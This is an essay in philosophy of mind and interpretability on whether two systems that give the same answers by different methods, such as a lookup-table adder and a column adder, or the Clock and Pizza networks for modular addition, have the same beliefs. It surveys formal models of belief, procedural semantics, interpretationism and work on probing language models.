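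Bob has the same base as Ann and one more rule, which lets him infer "not A" from "if A, then C" and "not C", so he believes that it is not raining. Carol has only Ann's rule, but her base contains "If the match is not off, it is not raining" in place of Ann's conditional, so she also reaches the conclusion, in one step. Ann's conditional and Carol's are true in the same situations, yet Ann believes only the first and Carol only the second. The deduction model therefore distinguishes sentences that share an intension.

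The model also counts a sentence as believed however many steps it takes to derive. If Ann believed that it was raining and also believed a chain of a thousand conditionals, each starting where the previous one ended, she would count as believing the conclusion of the last one, since modus ponens would get her there eventually. To prevent this, we would have to build a limit on effort into the rules. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) want to capture only the inferences that a believer makes without conscious effort. They see no reason to think that a simple set of constraints on the believed sentences could describe these inferences, which depend on the possibly very complex mechanism that the believer uses to maintain its beliefs. Their model therefore includes the storage and retrieval of information.

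### Belief as the output of an algorithm

Halpern and colleagues don't require the mechanism to be a set of rules of inference. It can be any algorithm that always finishes. They describe an agent's local state as a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the agent's algorithm and ℓ is the rest of its data. Given a sentence and the data, A returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the agent knows the sentence to be true, "No" means that it doesn't know this (the sentence may still be true), and "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows. The formal clause is:

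(I, r, m) ⊨ Xᵢp if and only if A(p, ℓ) = "Yes", for A = algᵢ(r, m) and ℓ = dataᵢ(r, m)

Here i is the agent, r is one possible course of events, m is a time in it, and I is the whole system of such courses. The expressions algᵢ(r, m) and dataᵢ(r, m) stand for the agent's algorithm and data at that time. So Xᵢp, "agent i has algorithmic knowledge of p", is true when the agent's current algorithm returns "Yes" for p.

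The agent's state has to include the algorithm it uses, because having a correct algorithm available isn't enough. If one program always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No", then for any sentence, one of the two correctly indicates whether the agent knows it. But an agent able to run both still couldn't tell whether it knows the sentence, because it wouldn't know which program to use.

Despite the name "algorithmic knowledge", Halpern and colleagues describe Xᵢp as a notion of belief, since an algorithm can answer "Yes" when p is false. They call an algorithm sound if its definite answers are always correct. A "Yes" guarantees knowledge in the standard sense only if the algorithm is sound.

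The clause covers much of Konolige's model as a special case. If B is finite and there is a mechanical way to tell what R can derive from it, we can put B in the agent's data and let R determine the algorithm. Konolige also allows rules for which no such method exists, and an algorithm that must always finish can't reproduce those.

### The two adders

To apply the clause to the adding machines, we must turn them into programs that answer queries. Given a sentence of the form "m + n = k", each machine adds m and n in its usual way and returns "Yes" if the result is k and "No" if it isn't. It returns "?" for a sentence of any other form. Two faulty machines are useful for comparison. One is a table with the cell for 36 + 59 changed to 94, and the other is the column adder with the broken carry.

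| Machine | "36 + 59 = 95" | "59 + 36 = 95" | "36 + 59 = 85" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column adder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Table with one wrong cell | No | Yes | No |
| Column adder with broken carry | No | No | Yes |

Under the standard logic, all four machines believe the first two sentences. The algorithmic clause gives much better results. Under it, the broken column adder believes that 36 + 59 = 85, which seems right if it believes anything. The table with the wrong cell believes that 59 + 36 = 95 but does not believe that 36 + 59 = 95, even though those sentences are synonymous by Moschovakis's criterion. Every working machine believes that 36 + 59 = 95 but does not believe that 95 = 95, because "95 = 95" is not in the form it can handle.

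The two working machines, however, get the same reports, whatever sentence is chosen. The clause depends on A only through the value of A(p, ℓ). If two programs return "Yes" to exactly the same sentences, then for every p, Xp is true of both or of neither.

The clause even ignores some differences in output. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the logic can't distinguish "No" from "?", because both mean that the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and colleagues define a separate notion of awareness, on which an agent is aware of p if its algorithm returns "Yes" or "No", but this also depends only on what the algorithm returns.

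The value of A(p, ℓ) also doesn't depend on how we divide the machine into algorithm and data. We could treat the 10,000 cells as data that a very simple algorithm consults or as part of the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that a secret key for decoding messages can count as data or as part of the decoding procedure, depending on the application.

Konolige's model gives the same result. For the table, let B contain 10,000 sentences, one for each cell, and let R be empty. For the column adder, let B contain only the 100 sums of two single digits, and let R contain a single rule that carries. From "3 + 5 = 8" and "6 + 9 = 15", the rule derives "36 + 59 = 95" by keeping the 5 and adding the carried 1 to the 8. Applied to every suitable pair of premises, it yields the other 9,900 sums. The two believers have different bases and rules but the same 10,000 sentences, and the truth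 condition depends only on whether a sentence is among them.

If the column adder instead derived each sum in smaller steps, with intermediate sentences such as "3 + 5 + 1 = 9", those sentences would be among its beliefs but not the table's. The machines' reports about sums of two numbers would still match, but the machines would no longer be answer-equivalent over the whole internal language, because only the column adder could confirm a sum of three numbers.

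A formal model can therefore draw fine distinctions between beliefs without distinguishing how the believer computed the answer. Both models distinguish sentences that are true in all the same situations, but they give the same belief reports for any two programs that accept the same sentences.

Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for every finite set of sentences, there is a model with a bare list, and another with an algorithm, in which the agent knows exactly the sentences in that set. The algorithm in the second model simply returns "Yes" only for those sentences. (For infinite sets, this works only if there is a mechanical way to tell which sentences belong.) We can therefore replace a program with a list of the sentences it accepts without changing any report about what the agent knows, just as we can when we replace the column adder with the table.

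### Where the algorithm does make a difference

The theory gives every agent an algorithm, and Halpern and colleagues introduce it with cases in which different algorithms affect what agents know by producing different answers. An expert blackjack player and a novice can have the same information but use very different algorithms to decide whether to draw another card. Two computers can receive the same encrypted message, but only the one with an efficient way to decode it has algorithmic knowledge of its contents. The adders are unusual because we have stipulated that their answers are the same.

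The framework can still represent the difference between the two adders in their local algorithms. Halpern and colleagues say that the local algorithm captures an agent's operational knowledge, or "knowing how", while the data capture its factual knowledge, or "knowing that". One could say that the two adders know how to add in different ways but have the same beliefs about sums. This description depends on where one divides algorithm from data, which is partly a matter of choice.

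The framework treats an algorithm as finishing within one round, the model's unit of time, however many machine instructions it uses. But we can also spread a long computation over several rounds. Suppose a third machine finds 36 + 59 by counting up from 36, one number per round. After ten rounds it has reached 46 and can't yet return "Yes" to "36 + 59 = 95", which the table accepted in the first round. Until the counting machine finishes, the belief report is true of the table and false of the counting machine. But the two machines also answer the question differently during those rounds, so they were never answer-equivalent if "the same answers" means the same answers at the same times.

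The older notion of knowledge, which Halpern and colleagues keep alongside the new one, depends on the algorithm more directly. An agent implicitly knows p if p is true at every point in the system where the agent has the same local state. Since the algorithm is part of that state, a machine that uses a table uses one at all those points, and so it implicitly knows that it uses a table. The column adder implicitly knows that it does not. This distinguishes machines that give the same answers, but only in reports of facts that vary with the algorithm. Both machines, and the one with the broken carry, implicitly know that 36 + 59 = 95.

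Even the difference in self-knowledge can disappear under the algorithmic clause. If we extend both machines to return "Yes" to "This machine uses a table", both count as believing it, and the column adder's belief is false.

### Whether internal sentences behave differently

The clause for internal sentences doesn't refer to answers, so the argument above doesn't apply to it directly. Whether the clause can distinguish the two adders depends on what puts a sentence in the believer's set, C(w). The clause doesn't specify this, since C(w) can be any set of sentences. If C(w) consists of the sentences the machine would accept, the two adders have the same set and so the same beliefs.

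But the idea of an internal language suggests a stricter condition, that the machine must store the sentence somewhere. The table plausibly meets this condition for 36 + 59 = 95, since the position of the cell stands for "36 + 59" and its contents for "95". The column adder stores nothing about this sum before someone asks. On the strict reading, "It believes that 36 + 59 = 95" is therefore true of the table and false of the column adder, even though they give the same answers.

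So internal sentences can behave differently, but the difference depends only on whether the believer has stored the answer, which is only one aspect of how it reaches that answer. A machine that carries and a machine that counts have both stored nothing about 36 + 59, so on the strict reading neither has the belief. If two machines store the same 10,000 sums, but one goes straight to the right entry while the other reads through the list from the top, both have the belief on the strict reading.

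On the strict reading, there is also an exact point at which calculating becomes remembering. Suppose we again raise the column adder's base by one repeatedly. In base 59, the number 59 takes two digits, so the machine works out 36 + 59 from smaller sums. In base 60, 36 and 59 are each a single digit, and the machine looks up their sum in one cell. So the report is false of the base-59 machine and true of the base-60 machine. But it is implausible that this small change gives the machine a new belief about 36 + 59.

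A more familiar problem with requiring beliefs to be stored is that a person who has never considered whether there is a pink elephant in the room would not believe that there isn't one. The natural remedy is to also count sentences that the believer can easily derive, which is closer to Konolige's model. If "easily" means "in at most ten steps", the column adder believes that 36 + 59 = 95, but a machine that counts up 59 steps does not. Belief reports would then depend on the number of steps a method takes, but two quite different methods with the same number of steps would still receive the same reports.

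How a machine reaches its answer could also affect whether its internal sentence counts as a translation of the that-clause in a belief report. Suppose one machine stores "36 + 59 = 95" in decimal and another stores it in binary, as "100100 + 111011 = 1011111". For an English report to be true of both, both sentences must translate its that-clause. Sameness of truth conditions would be too weak a test, because "95 = 95" would also pass. A test that also compared structure would accept the decimal and binary sentences and reject "95 = 95", but it would ignore how each machine adds. A stricter test could also require the machines' symbols for addition to trigger the same operations, so that a symbol that triggers a lookup would differ in meaning from one that triggers carrying. On that test, two machines could store sentences that look the same and still have different beliefs. The hypothesis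 of an internal language doesn't determine which test is right, and the same choice arises for representational theories of belief in philosophy, which also treat beliefs as internal sentences.

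## Philosophical arguments about whether inner workings settle belief

Ann and Bob both believe that 9931 is prime. Ann divided 9931 by each of the 25 primes below 100 and got a remainder every time. Bob asked Ann. According to procedural semantics, "9931 is prime" expresses the same procedure in reports about Bob and about Ann. Bob has never run any such procedure, but the report about him is still true.

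The two adding machines, the table and the column adder, likewise reach their answers differently, but both can stand in the belief relation to the one procedure that "36 + 59 = 95" expresses. So even if procedural semantics is right about that-clauses, we need a further principle linking what a system runs to what it believes before we can conclude that the machines believe different things.

The simplest principle is that someone believes that p only if she has run the that-clause procedure for p. Bob is a counterexample, and so is anyone who believes that there are infinitely many primes, because nobody can check all the numbers. A more promising principle is about the believer's own symbols. Perhaps what "+" means to a machine depends on how the machine processes it. If so, two machines that process "+" differently mean different things by it, and the beliefs they express with it differ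 too.

### Information and use

Theories of mental content try to explain what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds that many of them rely on information, on use, or on both. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with, so some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p if the probability of p given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions.

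This definition doesn't help with arithmetic. Since 36 + 59 = 95 is true in every possible situation, its probability is 1 given any state, so any object carries the information as well as either machine does. Some theorists instead require that the state raise the probability of p. Then nothing carries the information, because the probability is already 1. Chalmers remarks that information seems to work less well for abstract concepts such as addition than for perception.

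According to use principles, what a state represents depends on what it causes. For example, conceptual-role theories, such as the one the philosopher Ned Block defended in 1986, hold that a symbol's meaning depends on the inferences it takes part in. To add 36 and 59, the column adder uses the fact that 6 + 9 is 15, but the table doesn't. If these inner steps contribute to the meaning of "+", then "+" means something different in each machine, and the English sentence "36 + 59 = 95" is too coarse to express the difference.

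One objection to the view that people who add by different methods mean different things by "+" is that they can disagree about a sum. Suppose Ann adds by carrying and Cy adds by rounding, so that he works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1. If Cy forgets to subtract the 1, he will say the answer is 96, while Ann says it is 95. They disagree, which they could not do if each meant something different by "+". Similarly, a programmer who replaces a lookup table with a carrying routine will test the new version on the old questions and expect the same answers, because the questions have not changed.

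A conceptual-role theorist can reply that only some transitions count towards meaning. If only the transitions from a question to its answer count, Ann and Cy mean the same by "+", and so do the two machines. To separate the machines without also separating Ann from Cy, the theorist would have to count the difference between looking up and carrying but ignore the difference between carrying and rounding, and there is no obvious reason to do so.

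### Fodor and Johnson-Laird on procedures

Procedural semantics also has a history in artificial intelligence and psychology, where the procedures have been the believer's own from the start. In the early 1970s the computer scientist William Woods built a system that answered geologists' questions about the Apollo moon rocks by turning each question into a procedure and running it on a database. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people understand a sentence by translating it into a mental program, much as a compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run.

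The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this approach in a 1978 article, "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". He argued that translating a sentence doesn't explain its meaning, because the translation needs a meaning too. If "The chair is in the kitchen" were translated into machine code, the code, taken literally, would be about fetching and comparing the contents of memory addresses, not about a chair. Fodor also pointed out that the same code might simulate either the Six-Day War or a game of chess, and that nothing in the code determines which. The column adder likewise goes through the same steps whether it is adding pence or marbles, so its steps alone can't determine what its states are about.

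One could connect the word "chair" to actual chairs by adding procedures that recognise them through the senses. Fodor thought this would revive verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of finding out whether it is true. Verificationism has trouble with changes of method. If Ann learns a faster test for primes, she can use it to settle a question she has wondered about for years. A strict verificationist would have to deny this, because the new test would change what "prime" means for her, and she would be answering a different question.

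In a reply the same year, Johnson-Laird argued that Fodor was wrong to equate procedural semantics with verificationism. A listener who understands a sentence has put together a program, but she doesn't have to run it, and checking whether the sentence is true is only one possible use of it. Someone who understands "the chair is in the kitchen" can use that understanding to check a claim, answer a question, or carry the chair there when asked.

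This seems a good answer to the charge of verificationism. It doesn't answer the example of chess and the war, since a program held in reserve has to be about something just as much as one that we run. It also weakens the connection between understanding an answer and the route used to reach it. If understanding "36 + 59 = 95" only requires having a suitable program available, a system can have that program and reach its answer in some other way, as Bob did when he asked Ann. Woods likewise came to allow that the procedure defining a word's meaning might be one that nobody could carry out in full.

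Linking meaning to method therefore creates a dilemma. If meaning depends on the method a believer actually uses, people change what they mean whenever they change their method. If meaning depends only on a procedure the believer grasps, two believers who grasp the same procedure can mean the same thing while using different methods.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Other philosophers think that facts about behaviour already settle what a system believes, so we don't need a link. In Daniel Dennett's version of this idea, the intentional stance, we assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts what the system does, the system really has those beliefs.

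If a customer buys a pen for 36p and a pad for 59p, we expect a shop till to show 95p, whether it has the table or the column adder inside. We expect this because we assume that the till aims to charge the total and believes that the total is 95p. We would expect the same of a till with the broken carry, but it would show 85p. To predict that, we have to consider how the till works, which Dennett called taking the design stance. For Dennett, then, differences in how an answer is computed belong to a different kind of explanation from explanations in terms of beliefs.

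Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state this position in general terms and call it interpretationism. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. It doesn't require each belief to have its own correlate inside the system, such as a particular neuron.

Stalnaker's 1984 book, quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, defines belief and desire together. To believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true. The definition mentions only dispositions to act, and the two working tills have the same ones, so on this definition they have the same belief. Stalnaker can still distinguish a working till from a broken one, because he treats ignorance of arithmetic as ignorance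 about language. The working tills act as if "36 + 59" and "95" named the same number, and the broken one doesn't.

Lewis's position is harder to classify. In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, he imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what happens inside his head, and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers contrasts this with Donald Davidson's approach, in which the interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour. For AI systems, Chalmers suggests a computational version of Lewis's approach, in which we work out a system's beliefs from its algorithm, its current states and relevant facts about its environment.

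An interpreter who starts from the algorithm can still assign the same beliefs to systems with different algorithms, just as 36 + 59 and 40 + 55 have the same total. Lewis thought of beliefs as states that play a certain causal role, and different mechanisms can play the same role. He also took contents to be sets of possibilities, so he distinguished contents no more finely than Stalnaker did.

One reason to let belief reports ignore differences in computation is that the same report can then explain systems that work differently. Chalmers considers the objection that we could explain everything an AI system does by its algorithm and never mention beliefs. He accepts that the algorithm will often give better predictions, but argues that such an explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, would not give the system's reasons for acting, and could miss generalisations. The tills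 illustrate the last point. "It believes that the total is 95p and aims to charge the total" explains what both tills do, and would also explain what a shopkeeper with an abacus does, whereas an explanation by algorithm would be different for each.

### Block's machine

Unlike interpretationism, representational theories of belief hold that a system believes that p only if it has an inner state that represents p and plays the right part in producing what it does. Fodor and Dretske both defended such theories. One argument for them is that a person can have two beliefs that would each explain her action and act on only one. Suppose Ann takes an umbrella to work, believing both that it will rain and that a colleague wants to borrow an umbrella. It could be that only the second belief moved her, though we can't tell this from her action. The natural explanation of how this could happen is that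 the beliefs are distinct states, only one of which caused her to act.

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough is in Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Two parties could type only finitely many strings of text in that time, and programmers store every string in which the machine's side of the conversation is sensible. When a judge types something, the machine searches for a stored string that begins with the judge's message and replies with the next part of it. After each later message, it searches for a string that begins with the whole conversation so far and replies in the same way.

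The machine will do as well in the test as an intelligent person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

No one could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 things to choose from at each turn, ten turns would give 10³⁰ possible sequences of remarks. Dennett and others have stressed that because the number of sequences grows so quickly, anything that does well in a long conversation must work in some other way. That is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. But Block's claim is about what intelligence consists in, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle.

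Block's argument shows that at least one way of producing sensible answers is incompatible with intelligence. It doesn't show that every difference in processing affects intelligence, and Block allowed that creatures whose minds work quite unlike ours could be intelligent.

It also needs a further premise to be an argument about belief. Many philosophers would reject the premise that only intelligent systems have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism lets very simple creatures have beliefs, and Chalmers's generalized attitudes extend even to thermostats. A better premise is that a belief must be able to explain many different actions. For example, Ann's belief that the shop shuts at five can help explain why she hurries, tells Bob to hurry, and gives up at ten past.

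In Block's machine, no single state or small group of states explains why it gives the same answer every time. It stores the reply "95" separately for a conversation that begins "Hello, what is 36 + 59?" and for one that begins "Good evening, what is 36 + 59?", and it has vast numbers of such entries. Someone could corrupt one entry without affecting the others. A chatbot connected to the column adder would use the same digit table and carrying step in every conversation. If the premise is right, "It believes that 36 + 59 = 95" could be true of the chatbot and false of Block's machine, even if the two gave the same answers for an hour.

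But the premise doesn't separate the adding machines from each other. Like Block's machine, the table gives stored answers, but it has a single cell for 36 + 59. If we connected the table to a chatbot, that cell could explain the chatbot's answer in any conversation, as well as what the chatbot charged for a pen and a pad. People also look things up in memory, and someone who has learned by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 believes it as much as someone who has to work it out.

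### What is believed, why, and how

The route by which someone reaches an answer could affect what we say she believes, what we say her belief rests on, or only how we explain the way she works. In ordinary language, Ann and Bob differ in what their beliefs rest on. We say that both believe that 9931 is prime, Ann because no smaller prime divides it and Bob because Ann told him.

Chalmers makes a similar distinction in his proposals for interpreting AI systems. His main proposal, thought logging, would record a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. Reason logging would also record which earlier attitudes helped to form later ones. Mechanism logging would record the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. Nobody yet has a broad and reliable way to produce such logs for a language model, but we can write them by hand for the adding machines.

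| Entry | Table | Column adder |
|---|---|---|
| Standing beliefs about sums | the 10,000 correct sums | the same |
| Judgements while working on 36 + 59 | 36 + 59 = 95 | 6 + 9 = 15; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; 36 + 59 = 95 |
| Reasons for the answer | none | 6 + 9 = 15; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Mechanism | reads one cell of a large table | uses a small table and carries |

The two machines have the same standing beliefs, because either will output 15 if given 6 + 9. But only the column adder uses this sum to work out 36 + 59. If an active state inside a machine can be a judgement in the loose sense, then while both machines are working on 36 + 59, "It is now judging that 6 + 9 = 15" is true of the column adder and false of the table.

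The link between the two beliefs also gives us a report that separates the machines:

"It believes that 36 + 59 = 95 because it believes that 6 + 9 = 15."

We can test this by changing the cell for 6 + 9 in each machine to 14. The column adder now returns 94 for 36 + 59, since it writes 4 and carries 1 as before, while the table still returns 95. So the report is true of the column adder and false of the table, although the two machines gave all the same answers before the change. Reports about reasons seem the best place to record most differences in computation, because they let us say that the machines agree about the sum but only one of them has a reason.

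The word "because" does not always introduce a reason for a belief. "It believes that 36 + 59 = 95 because its carrying step works" is also true of the column adder, but the fact that the step works is not something the machine believes, so it belongs in the mechanism log. Some differences in computation appear only in that log. For example, one lookup table might go straight to the right cell while another reads through the cells in order until it finds it. Neither table has a reason for its answer, and they differ only in mechanism.

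One might still hope to include the route to an answer in what is believed by making belief reports more precise. One proposal is to quote sentences in the reports, because a quotation can specify a belief more finely than a that-clause does. Lewis's format for describing Karl already contains a quoted sentence, but only to pick out a proposition, so another sentence that expresses the same proposition would do as well. In 1956 the philosopher W. V. Quine suggested replacing "believes that" with "believes true", a relation between a person and a sentence. Petros says that he lives in Los Angeles and denies that he lives in LA. In Quine's terms, we can say without contradiction that he believes true "I live in Los Angeles" and does not believe true "I live in LA".

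Quotation helps with Petros because he treats two sentences differently. The adding machines accept and reject exactly the same sentences, so quoting those sentences can't separate them. We could instead quote the working, and report that the column adder reached 95 through "6 + 9 = 15" and the table did not, but this would describe the machine's reasons, which a report with "because" could already do.

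A language model can also write out its working, known as a chain of thought. Chalmers points out that this text is already in sentences, which is the form a thought log needs. But we can't simply quote it as the log, because it often misdescribes the process that produced the answer and probably leaves out much of it. For example, a model may write "carry the 1" when it computed the sum without carrying.

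### Disagreements about belief in language models

Recent writers on language models disagree about whether to look for beliefs inside the model or in its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both, asking whether models have inner states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite several experiments as evidence that language models have internal representations. In one, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to represent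 a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for representation is strong. They think it is still an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

They also discuss the objection that a model may only have memorised its answers. If representing something is just carrying information about it, they say, a model can do so by memorising. But if representing requires something closer to reasoning, memorising may rule it out. They argue that models do more than memorise. For example, researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the Othello model's training, and it did equally well on those. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can only repeat what it has seen. It doesn't settle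 what to say about two systems that both get every question right, because their answers don't show which of them memorised.

The same limitation affects an argument that Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, so the tutor suspects that the student has memorised the answers to reused questions. Critics similarly deny that a model has some ability because its success on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to others. The argument needs a test that the student fails, and a student who had memorised every possible answer would never fail one. Against such a student, a critic would have to argue from how the answers came about, which the paper calls the etiological strategy. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither strategy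 decisive against ascribing beliefs to language models. They think we may ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour unless we have a special reason not to.

Lederman and Mahowald are also willing to start from behaviour. They consider the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. One problem is that a model can invent a name for something new and then use it. The name can't get its reference from the training text, because nobody used it there for that thing. This is easy to explain if models have beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist would count the success of that explanation as evidence that they do.

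Lederman and Mahowald also suggest that how a system produces a sentence can affect what the sentence means. A program that picks single words at random from its training text might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that this sentence as a whole means nothing, although a photocopy of the same words from a biography would be meaningful. The photocopier, unlike the random program, preserves the connection the biographer made between the words. Although this judgement is about a sentence rather than a belief, it shows that someone who finds beliefs in behaviour can still think that a sentence's causal history affects its meaning.

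Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, grant that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations of truth. They recommend looking inside language models for a practical reason, since the models' behavior gives us limited evidence but we can inspect and alter every activation. They want to know whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

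- Accuracy: it should mostly mark sentences correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: its marks should be logically consistent, and should stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

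No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

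Uniformity could separate two models that give the same answers. Suppose that one marks truth in the same way for every subject, and the other marks it differently for each subject. Only the first meets the criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the second would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that varied unpredictably would be of little use to us. Failing the test would therefore be weak grounds for saying that one model believes something different from the other. The criteria also concern how a model marks a sentence as true, not how it worked out that the sentence was true.

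Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify beliefs at all. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, and stop accepting it when a friend asks whether to lend the client money. An inner state of acceptance could be accurate, coherent, uniform and in use, and so meet all four criteria for belief. To tell the two apart, we have to see what happens when the evidence changes and when the stakes change, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also varies with the stakes.

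Friedman and Duede think that research on inner workings can be useful. They compare it to studying feathers, which can explain how birds fly only once we know that birds fly and that they do it by flapping their wings. They propose observing models across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and earlier exchanges, and using what we learn to guide research on their inner workings.

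This wider idea of behaviour also affects the comparison between the adding machines. They give the same answers to 10,000 questions, but they would respond differently to correction. Suppose we insist that 36 + 59 is 94, and each machine adjusts whichever stored sum it used. The table changes one cell and still gives 105 for 86 + 19. The column adder changes 6 + 9 to 14 in its small table, and then gets at least 100 sums wrong, including 86 + 19. An interpretationist who counts responses to correction as behaviour can therefore say that the two machines never had quite the same dispositions. If so, their beliefs may differ too, and we could detect the difference without opening either machine.

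## Experiments on small networks that learn the same function differently

The table and the column adder are imaginary, and their designer chose how each one works. Neural networks develop their methods through training, and two networks trained on the same sums can end up with different methods, although researchers disagree about how different they are.

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again from 0, so 40 + 30 = 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, so researchers can check every answer a network gives. The networks that learn these sums are also small enough for researchers to analyze their internal computations.

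Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a random 80 per cent of these sums and kept only the networks that got all the remaining sums right. Each network takes two numbers and gives 59 logits, one for each possible answer. Some networks had ordinary attention, which can weigh the two inputs differently from one sum to the next. Others had constant attention, which always weighs them equally, so the later layers receive little more than the two inputs added together.

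A network first replaces each input number with a learned list of numbers, called its embedding. Zhong and colleagues examined one network of each type closely. In both, the embeddings formed circles, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. Each number is k places further round the circle than the one before, so the numbers are in their usual order when k = 1, but 17 places separate consecutive numbers when k = 17.

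### Adding angles and averaging points

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described a method, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock, for adding numbers on such a circle. Turning through one angle and then another adds the two numbers, and the sum wraps around automatically, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, on which numbers lie along a line.

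1. Place a and b on the circle, at angles wa and wb.
2. Add the angles, using the formulas cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Compare the result with the position of each possible answer c, by computing cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc.

The expression in Step 3 equals

cos w(a+b−c),

which is the score for c. The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or 59 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

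Step 2 multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can't. Zhong and colleagues found that their network with constant attention used another method, which they call Pizza. It takes the point halfway between a and b, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The sum of a pair determines which line through the centre its midpoint lies on, and the difference a − b determines how far along that line it lies. These lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza, and the network has to find the right slice.

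The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative, so midpoints for the same sum can fall on opposite sides of the centre. The network has to treat both sides alike, which it can do with absolute values. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b).

The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each c, as in Clock, gives the score

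|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c).

These networks can easily compute absolute values because their hidden units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. Adding the output of one unit that receives x to the output of another that receives −x gives |x|. In a simpler network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed weight by weight, 44 hidden units computed absolute values in this way for a single circle, and their combined output closely followed a cosine.

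Suppose k = 1, a = 10 and b = 39. Clock gives 49 a score of 1. For Pizza, a − b is −29, so 49 scores only |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. This factor is the same for every c, so both methods rank 49 first, with 48 and 50 tied for second. But 49 beats 48 by about 0.006 in Clock and by about 0.00015 in Pizza. The Pizza margin is smaller because 10 and 39 are almost opposite each other on this circle, so their midpoint is very near the centre, where all the slices meet.

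### Why the networks use several circles

Even a lead of 0.006 is small, but a network can increase it by adding up scores from circles with different frequencies, because each circle puts different wrong answers next to the right one. The main circles in the Pizza network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. The right answer, 49, is next to 42 and 56 on the first circle, 29 and 10 on the second, and 45 and 53 on the third. If the three circles count equally, the Clock scores for 49 add up to 3, and no other answer gets more than about 1.94.

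Using several circles also helps Pizza with pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. For 10 and 39, the factors on the three circles are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the total for the correct answer, 49, is 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the next-best answers.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing circles from the trained networks. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The other network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

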